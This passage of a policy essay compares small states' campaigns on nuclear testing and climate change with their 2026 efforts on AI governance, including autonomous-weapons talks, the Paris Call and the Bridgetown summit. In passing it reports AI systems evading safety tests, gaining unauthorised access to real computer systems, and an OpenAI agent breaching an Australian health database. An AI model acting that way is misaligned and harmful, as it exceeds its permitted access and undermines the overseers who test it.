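Another approach compares what each government asked for with what it got. By that measure AOSIS did badly at Kyoto, where it got about a quarter of the cut it had proposed for developed countries. But if those countries would otherwise have agreed to nothing, the islands' demand may have helped. A government that asks for what the United States already wants will score well even if it does nothing to bring it about. *AOSIS in the UNFCCC Negotiations* (Betzold, Paula Castro and Florian Weiler, 2012) examined whether the alliance's members still took common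 positions as the talks became more complicated. Unity is easier to measure than influence, but a united bloc can still fail to get what it asks for.

No study can rerun the negotiations without the islands, but the campaigns differ in how much the islands' part mattered:

- **The ICJ climate opinion** owes most to them. Pacific students proposed it, Vanuatu led the drafting, and no great power wanted it enough to start the process.
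- **The 1.5°C goal** also began with the islands. Other poor countries joined them, and scientists at Climate Analytics, a German research institute, supplied much of the evidence that they used. The American and European governments then backed the goal partly for their own reasons.
- **The loss and damage fund** was an island idea for three decades, but governments created it in the year that floods devastated Pakistan, which was then chairing the main bloc of developing countries.
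- **The nuclear ban** owes more to Austria, Mexico, the Red Cross and ICAN. Pacific countries contributed survivors' testimony and a fifth of the ratifications that brought it into force.

### American pressure

In February 2026 the State Department sent a cable to every US embassy and consulate, telling diplomats to persuade other governments to press Vanuatu to withdraw its draft climate resolution, which the cable said "could pose a major threat to US industry". The cable also said that the other G7 countries, China, Saudi Arabia and Russia shared American concerns about "aspects" of the text, according to *Trump administration urges nations to call for the withdrawal*, an Associated Press report published by iNFOnews. Vanuatu's climate envoy told RNZ that his country would continue to pursue the resolution.

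When the Assembly voted in May, Saudi Arabia and Russia were the only governments on that list to join the United States in voting No. The Irish Examiner's *UN backs historic climate crisis ruling, despite US attempts to stop resolution* reports that Britain, France and Germany voted Yes. China also voted Yes. The US pressure may still have worked in part. Vanuatu had wanted a vote by the end of March, and it gave up the register of climate damage before the vote took place. Other rich countries also worried about liability, so it is impossible to say how much of that concession was due to Washington.

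Global Government Forum's *Draft UN resolution seeks to turn International Court of Justice decision* reports that Vanuatu's climate minister, Ralph Regenvanu, had chosen the Assembly because opponents could block the idea in other forums, such as climate summits. He was right about the summits. At the 2025 conference in Brazil, Saudi Arabia called any mention of the ICJ opinion a "red, red line". In Antalya a year later, governments failed to adopt the conference's main political text (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026). *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) blames the EU for insisting that the text mention moving away from fossil fuels. Six months earlier, 141 governments had voted for a resolution that urged moving away from fossil fuels.

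The United States had more success in October 2025 at the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, where Pacific islands had long campaigned for a charge on ships' emissions. The US threatened supporters of a weaker version of the charge with visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions, and members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. Those threats concerned ships and trade, so governments had much more to lose than they did over a non-binding resolution.

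### Aid, defence and dependence

Governments that rely on foreign money may also hold back before anyone threatens them. In *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?*, Axel Dreher, Peter Nunnenkamp and Rainer Thiele (2008) analysed 143 countries between 1973 and 2002 and found that US aid did buy votes, especially when it came as grants or general budget support. This result is an average over many votes, so it is weak evidence of how a government votes when it thinks its country's survival is at stake.

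In December 2017 President Trump threatened to cut aid to countries that voted for a General Assembly resolution criticising his recognition of Jerusalem as Israel's capital. The resolution passed by 128 votes to nine, with the Marshall Islands, Micronesia, Nauru and Palau among the nine against. These four countries had usually voted with Israel and the United States before, so the threat may not explain their votes.

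The Compact of Free Association ties the Marshall Islands to the United States more closely than ordinary aid would. Washington promised the country $2.3 billion over 20 years, or roughly $3,000 a year for each resident, and Marshallese citizens can live and work in the United States. Yet the Marshall Islands sued the US government in 2014, and in 2026 all three countries with Compacts helped Vanuatu prepare a resolution that Washington was trying to stop. The Marshallese government seems more careful when American military interests are directly involved, as they are in the nuclear ban.

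Tuvalu has made a similar bargain with Australia. Under a treaty that took effect in 2024, Australia admits up to 280 Tuvaluans a year and promises help after disasters or a military attack. In return, Tuvalu must get Australia's agreement before making security arrangements with any other state. More than a third of Tuvalu's people have applied for the visas. For them the treaty may be worth more than any court opinion, but it leaves their government less free to disagree with Australia, a large coal exporter.

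### Is vulnerability a performance?

Some critics think island governments exaggerate their weakness because donors reward it. Donors have noticed that these governments need money. According to an American diplomatic cable that WikiLeaks published in 2010, the EU's climate commissioner suggested that AOSIS countries "could be our best allies" because they needed financing.

Outsiders also use the islands' distress for their own purposes. Carol Farbotko (2010), in *Wishful Sinking*, argued that environmentalists and journalists treat Tuvalu as a laboratory whose disappearance would finally prove that climate change is a crisis. This view gives little attention to Tuvaluans who intend to stay. The picture of a sinking country can also be wrong in detail. Paul Kench and colleagues (2018), in *Patterns of Island Change and Persistence*, compared images of Tuvalu's 101 islands and found that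 their total land area grew by 2.9% between 1971 and 2014 because waves piled up sediment on many shores.

Tuvalu is still at risk despite that finding. An island can gain land while floods become more frequent and salt ruins its groundwater, and by 2100 much of the country may be under water at high tide. But opponents can easily rebut a government that talks about islands vanishing, so it does better to describe the floods and the salty groundwater.

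A government can need money and still be right about who caused the damage, just as victims in a lawsuit can want compensation without weakening their evidence. Dependence on donors is a more serious problem because it can change what governments ask for. A grant for a sea wall is easier to get than a cut in the donor's emissions, and an official who spends the year writing grant applications has less time for negotiations.

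### Whose campaign is it?

Island governments depend heavily on outside lawyers and campaigners because their own missions are small. A handful of diplomats in New York had to take Vanuatu's text through months of consultations while keeping up with their other UN work. Outside help is often free, but the organisations that provide it have their own aims.

The nuclear lawsuits are the most worrying example. American disarmament groups were deeply involved, and the Marshall Islands' voting record at the UN did not match what its lawyers told the Court. Tony de Brum, the minister behind the cases, lost his seat in parliament in November 2015, four months before the hearings. The litigation seems to have gone further than the country's own diplomacy.

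Vanuatu's campaign is a good answer to this criticism. Pacific students began it, and Vanuatu kept the same position for five years, through several changes of prime minister and despite the American hostility it provoked. Foreign lawyers wrote much of the argument, but this persistence shows that Vanuatu was not simply following its advisers.

### The split over seabed mining

Island governments do not always meet the standard they urge on others. President Heine told the General Assembly in September 2026 that "there are no do overs" in governing the oceans, and that the Marshall Islands had joined a group of 45 nations seeking a moratorium on seabed mining, as PINA reported. Palau and Micronesia share her alarm. Nauru, another AOSIS member, sponsors a subsidiary of a Canadian mining company, and in 2021 invoked a clause that gave the international regulator two years to finish its mining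 rules. The Cook Islands is exploring for minerals in its own waters.

Nauru's case is awkward because the seabed it wants to open lies outside any country's waters. If mining there damages fisheries, other countries will share the loss while Nauru and the company collect most of the income. The islands' complaint against the large emitters is much like this. Nauru can reply that foreign companies stripped it of phosphate, that it has few other sources of income and that seabed metals could go into batteries, but rich countries make similar arguments for new gas fields.

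The islands lose some diplomatic standing through their inconsistency, because a bloc whose members disagree in public about one irreversible risk will find it harder to insist on precaution about another. Their legal claim about emissions is not weakened, since a court would not excuse a coal exporter because Nauru wanted to mine nickel.

### What the gains had in common

Five conditions recur in the successful campaigns: visible victims, a scientific record that opponents could not easily dispute, an existing rule or procedure to build on, a large voting bloc, and a clear demand.

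| Campaign | Victims | Science | Legal hook | Large bloc | Clear demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshallese petition, 1954 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | Tests continued |
| Palau's court request, 2011–12 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Never reached a vote |
| Nuclear lawsuits, 2014–16 | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No | Yes | Dismissed |
| 1.5°C goal, 2015 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Adopted |
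| Nuclear ban, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Adopted without nuclear-armed states |
| Loss and damage fund, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Weak | Yes | Yes | Created, with little money |
| ICJ climate opinion, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unanimous |

Seven campaigns are too few to separate the effects of five conditions, and some of the entries are judgement calls. But all three failures had visible victims, so visible suffering was not enough to secure a gain. A large bloc was the only condition present in every gain and absent from every failure. It was also the condition the islands could control most, because diplomats could recruit supporters but could not produce a scientific consensus or a treaty clause when they needed one.

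A bloc can only deliver what governments can decide by vote or consensus. The four successful campaigns produced a goal, a treaty, a fund and a legal opinion, all of which governments could approve at a conference. The islands still needed wealthy states to pay into the fund, high-emitting states to cut emissions and nuclear-armed states to dismantle their warheads.

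## What small states have done about AI

Small states have worked on AI much as they did on nuclear weapons and climate change, through regional declarations, General Assembly votes and a summit. By early December 2026 they had gathered wide support but had not won a legal limit on any AI model or AI weapon. Finland, Norway and Singapore, all rich, pressed mainly for control of the most capable models, while Caribbean governments cared at least as much about getting the means to use and test AI themselves.

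### Regional declarations on autonomous weapons

The longest campaign concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human making the final decision. Not all of them use AI, but AI can worsen the legal and humanitarian problems they raise, according to the UN view quoted in Grenada Chronicle's *Why have UN efforts to regulate 'killer robots' stalled?* (2026). Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers.

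Costa Rica, which abolished its army in 1948, took the discussion of autonomous weapons outside Geneva by hosting a conference in Belén in February 2023. More than 30 Latin American and Caribbean governments agreed there on a communiqué calling for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty that would ban some of these weapons and regulate the rest. That September, the members of CARICOM, the Caribbean Community, made the same demand in a declaration adopted in Trinidad and Tobago.

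The Caribbean governments also worried that armed groups could get hold of these weapons. For most of their countries, gangs are a more immediate danger than a foreign army. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, said in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even build, including for criminals.

West African governments followed with a similar communiqué from Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024. The regional texts gave diplomats from more than 40 countries an agreed position to take to New York. But they contain no obligations, and few of the governments that adopted them were likely to build such weapons anyway. Unlike the Rarotonga treaty, the texts also have no protocol for outside powers to sign.

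Austria then led a series of resolutions in the General Assembly. The first passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to four, with 11 abstentions, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The second passed a year later by 166 to three and led to informal talks in New York in May 2025. The third passed in December 2025 by 164 to six. The United States supported the first two but voted against the third.

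These majorities are much larger than the 113 votes that opened talks on the nuclear ban in 2016, but none of the three resolutions started treaty negotiations. A better guide to support for a treaty comes from October 2026, when nearly 100 countries agreed that it was important to adopt binding rules quickly, as Grenada Chronicle reported.

### Two more years of talks in Geneva

In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The last chance to start negotiating one close to that schedule was the convention's review conference in Geneva, from 16 to 21 November 2026. Any of the 128 parties could block a decision.

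Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and opposed the European Union's right to speak. The conference never formally adopted its agenda, and delegates spent the week in informal meetings. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Diplomats quoted in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye also resisted binding rules. Other diplomats counted NATO members, China and Iran among the supporters of a new convention. The two accounts cannot both be fully right, since Britain, Türkiye and the United States belong to NATO. Governments may also have meant very different things by "supporting a convention".

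Negotiators announced a compromise at 4:30 on the last morning of the talks. Governments will use 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, explained the wording in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). The text does not use the word "negotiate", and Russia insisted on removing a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. The instrument could therefore become a treaty or a set of optional guidelines.

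Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland all wanted firm rules, but they softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Their choice is understandable, since the compromise keeps the main arms producers in the talks, but Russia will still have a veto in 2028, as it did in 2026.

Rauf said that the states most committed to a treaty are increasingly willing to negotiate one elsewhere if talks in the convention remain blocked. Norway did this in 2007, after talks on cluster munitions stalled in the same convention. It began a separate series of meetings, the Oslo Process, which produced a ban the following year. Moving the talks would also help small states, because many Caribbean and Pacific countries have never joined the convention and so have no vote there. The drawback is that the countries with the weapons might not take part, as happened when the nuclear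 ban was written. Rauf expects the decision to depend on what the next two years of talks produce.

### Finland and Norway's call for control

During the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, gave the count in UN News' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The Security Council met to discuss AI on 23 September, the day Guterres warned against a "race to the bottom on AI safety", as quoted in Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026).

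Finland and Norway had published a joint statement two days earlier. It opens by noting that capable AI systems had recently got around safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The text, released as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), then makes three demands:

- **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before they release a model and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks.
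- **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- **UN members** should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

The last demand is the most ambitious and the most cautiously worded. Finland and Norway did not suggest where to set the thresholds or what governments should do if one was crossed. The statement uses the word "mandatory" only for testing and does not specify who would make testing compulsory, so The Straits Times overstated it by describing it as a call for binding international oversight.

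Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 states signed at the launch, as did the president of the European Commission. Ten of those states are small by the standard of the Forum of Small States, but most of the ten are rich and none is a Pacific island or Caribbean country. Kenya and South Africa extended the list beyond Europe and the wealthy states of Asia and the Gulf. Kazakhstan, which has experience as a nuclear test site, also signed. Neither the United States nor China was on the list.

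By 20 November the number of states had grown to 32, which is quick progress for two months. But signing does not oblige a government to pass a law, pay for an institution or stop buying models from a company that ignores the demands.

### Singapore's idea of a convention

Singapore signed the Finnish and Norwegian statement and then went a little further. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the Assembly on 26 September that governments should explore all options, "including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention, such as the 1992 climate treaty, sets out principles and creates institutions but leaves detailed limits to later agreements.

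In *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, Garekar (2026) reports that Balakrishnan also suggested an international body for technical standards. As models he named the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates the world's telephone and radio networks, and the IAEA, which oversees the peaceful use of nuclear technology. He wanted rigorous testing before companies deploy a system, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and a way to intervene when they go wrong. He listed the dangers as loss of control, misuse by people trying to build weapons of mass destruction, and widespread political and economic disruption.

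But Balakrishnan did not ask anyone to stop. "It is too late to call for a halt," he said, citing the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies that already have frontier models. That same month, the executives of several AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, called for a slowdown. Balakrishnan was not contradicting them, since a slowdown is less than a halt, but a non-developer state had chosen to ask for no more restraint than some developers were already recommending.

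In climate negotiations, Tuvalu and its allies held out for 1.5°C for six years against most large economies, whereas Singapore began with what it thought the great powers might tolerate on AI. It may have judged them correctly, and as a trading hub with close ties to both Washington and Beijing, it has good reasons for caution. Balakrishnan presented his convention as one option among several and did not submit a draft, so the newspaper's word "proposes" makes it sound firmer than it was. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, made a similar appeal for a common legal framework.

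The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and Andorra, Iceland and San Marino were among the first to sign. The treaty requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but it does not limit how powerful a model a company may build.

### The Paris Call

The Finnish and Norwegian statement asked companies to act without asking them to sign, but President Macron of France sought their signatures. On 9 November he hosted leaders and company executives, most of them by video, and six governments and ten companies endorsed a declaration called the Paris Call. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and all but one had already signed the September statement. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and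 France's Mistral. Two weeks later, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and create a public repository for them. They also accept responsibility according to their role and commit to strict compliance with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, with independent third-party evaluation.

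The repository could be particularly useful to a country like Barbados, which cannot test a frontier model itself but could read the results of others' tests. Comparable results would also help a small health ministry or central bank choose between suppliers.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but the signatories agreed on no shared limits to the risks a company may take. A developer could therefore publish an alarming test result and release the model anyway. The promise to follow national standards is similarly weak, because it requires only as much as the national authority does. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

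CeSIA's criticism is fair, but a weak public promise can still be useful. If OpenAI or Anthropic fails to publish its evaluations in the agreed form, any government or journalist can point that out, but nobody can hold Google to the declaration because it has not signed.

### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados, which has about 280,000 people, co-hosted the next meeting, the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, with the UN on 23 November. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, had unusual diplomatic standing because of the Bridgetown Initiative, her 2022 plan to change how international lenders treat countries exposed to climate disasters. The UN expected about 150 participants, including ministers from Finland and Norway, company leaders, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. More than 250 took part, according to a report for the news agency Xinhua by 谭 (2026), *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*.

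Guterres called on governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", backed by independent and credible oversight (Grenada Chronicle, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight*, 2026). Later that day, he described the call from Bridgetown more modestly, as a request that governments "begin discussions" on such a framework. According to the UN report carried by allAfrica (2026), the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that could not otherwise implement these measures.

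Gill had said three days earlier that the framework was "not a treaty" and "not regulation," but something countries could use to build their own safety systems. So if governments meet the deadline, regulators will probably have a useful guide, but developers will have no new legal duty unless a national parliament creates one. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so someone else will have to press governments to finish the work.

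Mottley made the most specific demand of the day in a public conversation with Guterres, where she argued that the power to say "No more" to an AI company "has to be a condition of the sale". According to allAfrica, a questioner asked her about an AI company whose agent broke into a Barbadian bank, and about an emergency in which Barbados needed a "kill switch" to shut off a company's models. Mottley agreed that the company should pay for the break-in and that her government should have the switch.

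A government could write such a condition into a contract without waiting for a treaty. The condition would help if a model that Barbados had bought for its hospitals or tax office malfunctioned, but not in the bank example if someone abroad was running the agent, because Barbados would not be the customer. Mottley would then have to rely on her other demand, that the company pay, and Barbados would still have to identify the agent and find a court able to enforce the claim.

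Barbados is also a very small customer, and a large supplier might rather lose its business than change a standard contract. Macron said in a video message to the summit that accepting the Paris Call's principles should be a condition of access to markets. The EU could threaten to withhold that access more credibly than a single Caribbean government could.

Participants asked governments, businesses and philanthropies to give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI models. The summit issued a Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the Global South's ability to use and manage AI, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

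In July the Caribbean Telecommunications Union said the region needed a framework to guide how countries develop and introduce AI, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Caribbean charts united course for artificial intelligence* (2026). In September Sebastian Bastian, a Bahamian minister, called for small island states to be included in global AI initiatives from the outset. He warned in The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026) that access to the technology would mean little without the capacity to use and sustain it.

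Mottley defended the request for more computing power at a summit about safety by arguing that a country unable to understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people, so safety and inclusion are inseparable. Good evidence supports her. Gill said that rich countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. A UN scientific panel reported the day before the summit that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including Caribbean creoles. American or Chinese testers are unlikely to find those faults, because few of them speak the languages. A shared pool of chips could run tests in those languages and would be far too small to train a rival to the leading models.

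Money for testing in poorer countries and limits on the strongest models are separate goals, and a donor can pay for the first to avoid discussing the second. Island governments have had the same problem with donors who pay for sea walls to avoid discussing emissions cuts. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the summit that AI was in some ways moving "faster than the speed of safety". He also said its spread in the Global South needed to speed up, which would clearly benefit companies that sell AI.

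The summit also gave some attention to limits. Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, which is close to what Finland and Norway had asked for. Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had responded to her country's call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

The organisers excluded military uses of AI from the discussions, two days after the talks on autonomous weapons had ended in Geneva. This may have made it easier for the United States to send a diplomat, although the organisers did not give that as a reason. As a result, the Caribbean's largest AI meeting of the year did not take up the region's most developed position on AI, the 2023 demand for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Guterres raised the subject anyway, calling it "absolutely unacceptable" for a machine to choose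 whom to kill.

The organisers did not plan to negotiate a text either, so no government could block or weaken the outcome, and Barbados avoided the eleven rounds of consultations that Vanuatu's climate resolution had needed. But other governments did not negotiate the wording of the Bridgetown call or vote on it, so Barbados cannot quote it back to them as Vanuatu can quote its resolution.

| | Finnish and Norwegian call | Paris Call | Bridgetown call |
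|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2026 | 21 September | 9 November | 23 November |
| Main request | Testing, common standards and a possible international institution | Comparable evaluations and accountability for developers | Talks on a risk framework, and investment in poorer countries' AI capacity |
| Governments | 32 states and the European Commission | 18 heads of state and government | Issued by the summit, with no negotiated text |
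| AI companies | None at launch | 11 AI leaders | Some took part in the summit |
| Legally binding | No | No | No |

### The Pacific's other priorities

The Pacific countries that led on nuclear testing and climate change have been much less prominent on AI. Hasenkamp (2026), in *What the Pacific UNGA speeches tell us about geopolitics and regionalism*, analysed the speeches that the 12 Pacific island members of the UN gave to the General Assembly in September 2026 and found that climate change and the oceans were still the most important issues for most of them. President Heine of the Marshall Islands, for example, devoted part of her speech to nuclear testing and seabed mining.

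This does not mean Pacific governments oppose limits on AI. Small foreign ministries have to specialise, and Vanuatu had spent the first half of the year getting its climate resolution through the Assembly. The governments that have taken up AI also acted separately from AOSIS, the islands' main coalition. Barbados and Singapore are both members, but Mottley spoke as a summit host and Balakrishnan delivered a national statement.

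Pacific leaders who want to stay out of the contest between the United States and China may have another reason to hesitate before campaigning on AI, which is at the centre of it. Nine of the 12 Pacific leaders objected to great-power rivalry in their region, up from four a year earlier, according to Hasenkamp. Palau's president, Surangel Whipps, told the Assembly that the Pacific was "not a theatre for geopolitical competition". The same leaders strongly supported multilateralism, however, so they might find it easier to back a proposal that came through the UN than one from either power.

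Near the start of his speech, *Fiji’s National Statement*, Fiji's president, Naiqama Lalabalavu, listed "rapid technological change" among the world's crises, along with disrupted supply chains and disinformation. He then said that such crises spread beyond where they begin. His examples were foreign wars, which push up fuel and food prices, and carbon from distant countries, which "takes our shorelines, our homes and our sacred places".

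## Whether AI risk gives small states the same standing

Fijian officials can point to shorelines that are eroding because of other countries' carbon emissions, but no island government can yet point to a comparable loss from AI. The parallel with nuclear tests and climate change therefore depends on who creates the risk, who has a say in it and who could cope if something went wrong.

### Three risks compared

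| | Nuclear tests in the Pacific | Climate change | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | Three governments | Nearly every country, large emitters most | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese |
| Who benefits | The testing states and the allies they protected | Everyone who uses fossil energy, rich countries most | More than a billion users, but developers and their home countries most |
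| Can victims be named? | Yes, including the 82 people on Rongelap and Ailinginae | Yes, after each flood or storm | Few so far |
| How settled is the science? | Settled for high doses, disputed for low ones | Settled on the cause, less so on local effects | Disputed, above all on catastrophe |
| Can harm be traced? | To the bombs, but rarely for a single cancer | To emissions, and loosely to particular states | Often to a model, if the developer shares its records |
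| Are some states more exposed? | Yes, those downwind | Yes, low-lying and poor ones | Yes for cyberattacks, no for extinction |

AI resembles nuclear testing more than climate change in who creates the risk. Tuvalu contributes slightly to climate change by burning diesel, but it has no part in training frontier models. Governments set off the bombs themselves, however, whereas companies build the models, so the United States and China would usually be legally responsible only for failing to supervise those companies.

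The benefits look more like those of fossil fuels, because people in every country use AI and many would miss it.

Harm from an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, could be easier to trace than a cancer or a flood because the agent's actions usually leave a log. But the developer normally holds the log, much as the United States held the fallout records. Clément Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face, has suggested making companies share full records of what their agents did, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

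### The case for the parallel

In July 2026 Guterres told governments in Geneva that AI amounted to an experiment on their own societies, run "without a plan and without consent" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). The Marshallese likewise accuse the United States of experimenting on them without their consent.

The charge is only partly fair to AI companies. By Guterres's own figures, AI reached a billion people in two years, and most of them presumably chose to use it, whereas the people of Rongelap did not choose to be exposed to a hydrogen bomb test. But someone who uses a chatbot accepts its risks only for herself. She cannot consent for her neighbours to the risk that a stranger will use the same model to plan a biological attack.

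Her government has no say in that risk either. Guterres said a handful of companies and countries held the computing power, data and talent behind the most advanced systems, and that most nations had played no part in decisions that would shape their futures. Americans can elect a Congress that would regulate Anthropic and OpenAI, while Kenyans cannot. Chinese citizens have no such vote, but their government can give orders to Chinese developers. According to premise 2 of the argument about risk imposition, having a say is what makes a shared risk fair. If that is right, nearly every state that doesn't develop advanced AI has a complaint.

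The developers' own warnings have no close precedent in the earlier campaigns. American and French officials played down the dangers of their nuclear tests. But at the Security Council on 23 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that poorly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". OpenAI's Sam Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI."

Such statements are not proof, because companies can gain from sounding alarmed. Warnings about a product's power also advertise it, and large firms can afford to comply with rules that might ruin small ones. The warnings are still useful to a government making a claim, because under the no-harm rule a state must take more care when it knows an activity is dangerous. They would make it hard for the American government to claim that it did not know.

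According to Xinhua, Altman also told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that those systems can be aligned, monitored and kept safe. Governments could hold him to that standard.

### What the permanent members told the Council

France held the Council's presidency that month, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting. It was the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes it easier to obtain expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons.

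Amodei wanted narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, along with common tests and ways for governments to verify what models can do. Neither he nor Altman asked the Council for a treaty stopping development. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian scientist who co-chairs the UN's AI panel, went further and called for governments to license frontier AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.

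The United States opposed new global controls on AI. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as saying that worries about control were no reason to pause development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". President Trump had said the day before that the United States would reject efforts to control the technology. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts his call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

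China favours international governance of AI, but its ambassador, Fu Cong, used part of his speech to the Council to attack American influence. He said countries should be free to choose their AI technology without taking sides, and accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony". He urged governments to promote open-source models, the approach many Chinese developers take, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

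Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls, as 谭 reported, and said any dialogue must be between governments and work by consensus. Britain's position was closest to France's. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the world could not leave preventing disaster to the companies. He promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

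Two of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council wanted international rules. Two others either opposed binding rules or wanted to leave rules to national governments. China wanted international governance that would not restrict the spread of its models. The United States or Russia alone could veto a binding resolution.

States that do not develop AI also spoke, including Liberia, whose ambassador, Lewis Brown, warned that hesitation now could become "tomorrow's catastrophe". Liberia has fewer than six million people, and four months earlier it was one of eight countries that voted against Vanuatu's climate resolution. Its warning suggests that AI risk could rally small states that did not support the islands on climate change.

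### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Three days later, the American and Chinese governments announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The agreement came out of Xi's state visit to Washington. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the visit produced no major breakthroughs.

The two governments used different names for the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", a term Trump prefers, and the Chinese State Council on an "AI Dialogue". Both statements promised an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November.

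US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel should let either government send a prompt warning about a serious incident involving its models. The talks were still pending on 17 November, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

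Even a vague arrangement could prevent one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. The teletype link that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis had the same purpose and did not limit either country's weapons.

The agreement is useful to other states mainly because, by setting it up, the two leading AI powers admitted that an incident in one country can endanger another and that the second country needs to know quickly. But they promised to warn only each other. At the Council, Bengio, Altman and Amodei had each called for wider incident reporting.

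### Whether the 2026 breaches count as cross-border harm

Australia had just experienced being left out. While the Council was meeting, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation describes the target as a database of health statistics. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government learned of the breach only in September. Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

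The breach plainly crossed a border, but it probably did not cause significant harm, which the no-harm rule requires. Also, the International Law Commission's articles on prevention apply only to activities with physical consequences, and reading a database has none in the ordinary sense.

Australia has a better argument from 1973, when it told the International Court of Justice that fallout from French nuclear tests violated its sovereignty whether or not anyone fell ill. It could make the same argument about an AI agent that enters its computers without doing damage. But governments disagree about whether entering another state's systems without damaging them breaks international law, and any such rule would bind states, not companies such as OpenAI.

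The American government would therefore be responsible only if it had failed to take reasonable care. In June it could have said that it did not foresee such an incident. That excuse became much weaker after Albanese's announcement and the warnings in the Council. The Corfu Channel ruling, which depended on what Albania must have known, would now count against the United States. A second breach like Australia's, in Barbados or anywhere else, would make a stronger legal case than the first.

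The delay in telling Australia is easier to condemn than the intrusion, because a government can say it should have been told sooner without proving damage. The Commission's articles already include a duty to notify other states of an emergency without delay, though a lawyer would still have to show that they apply to software.

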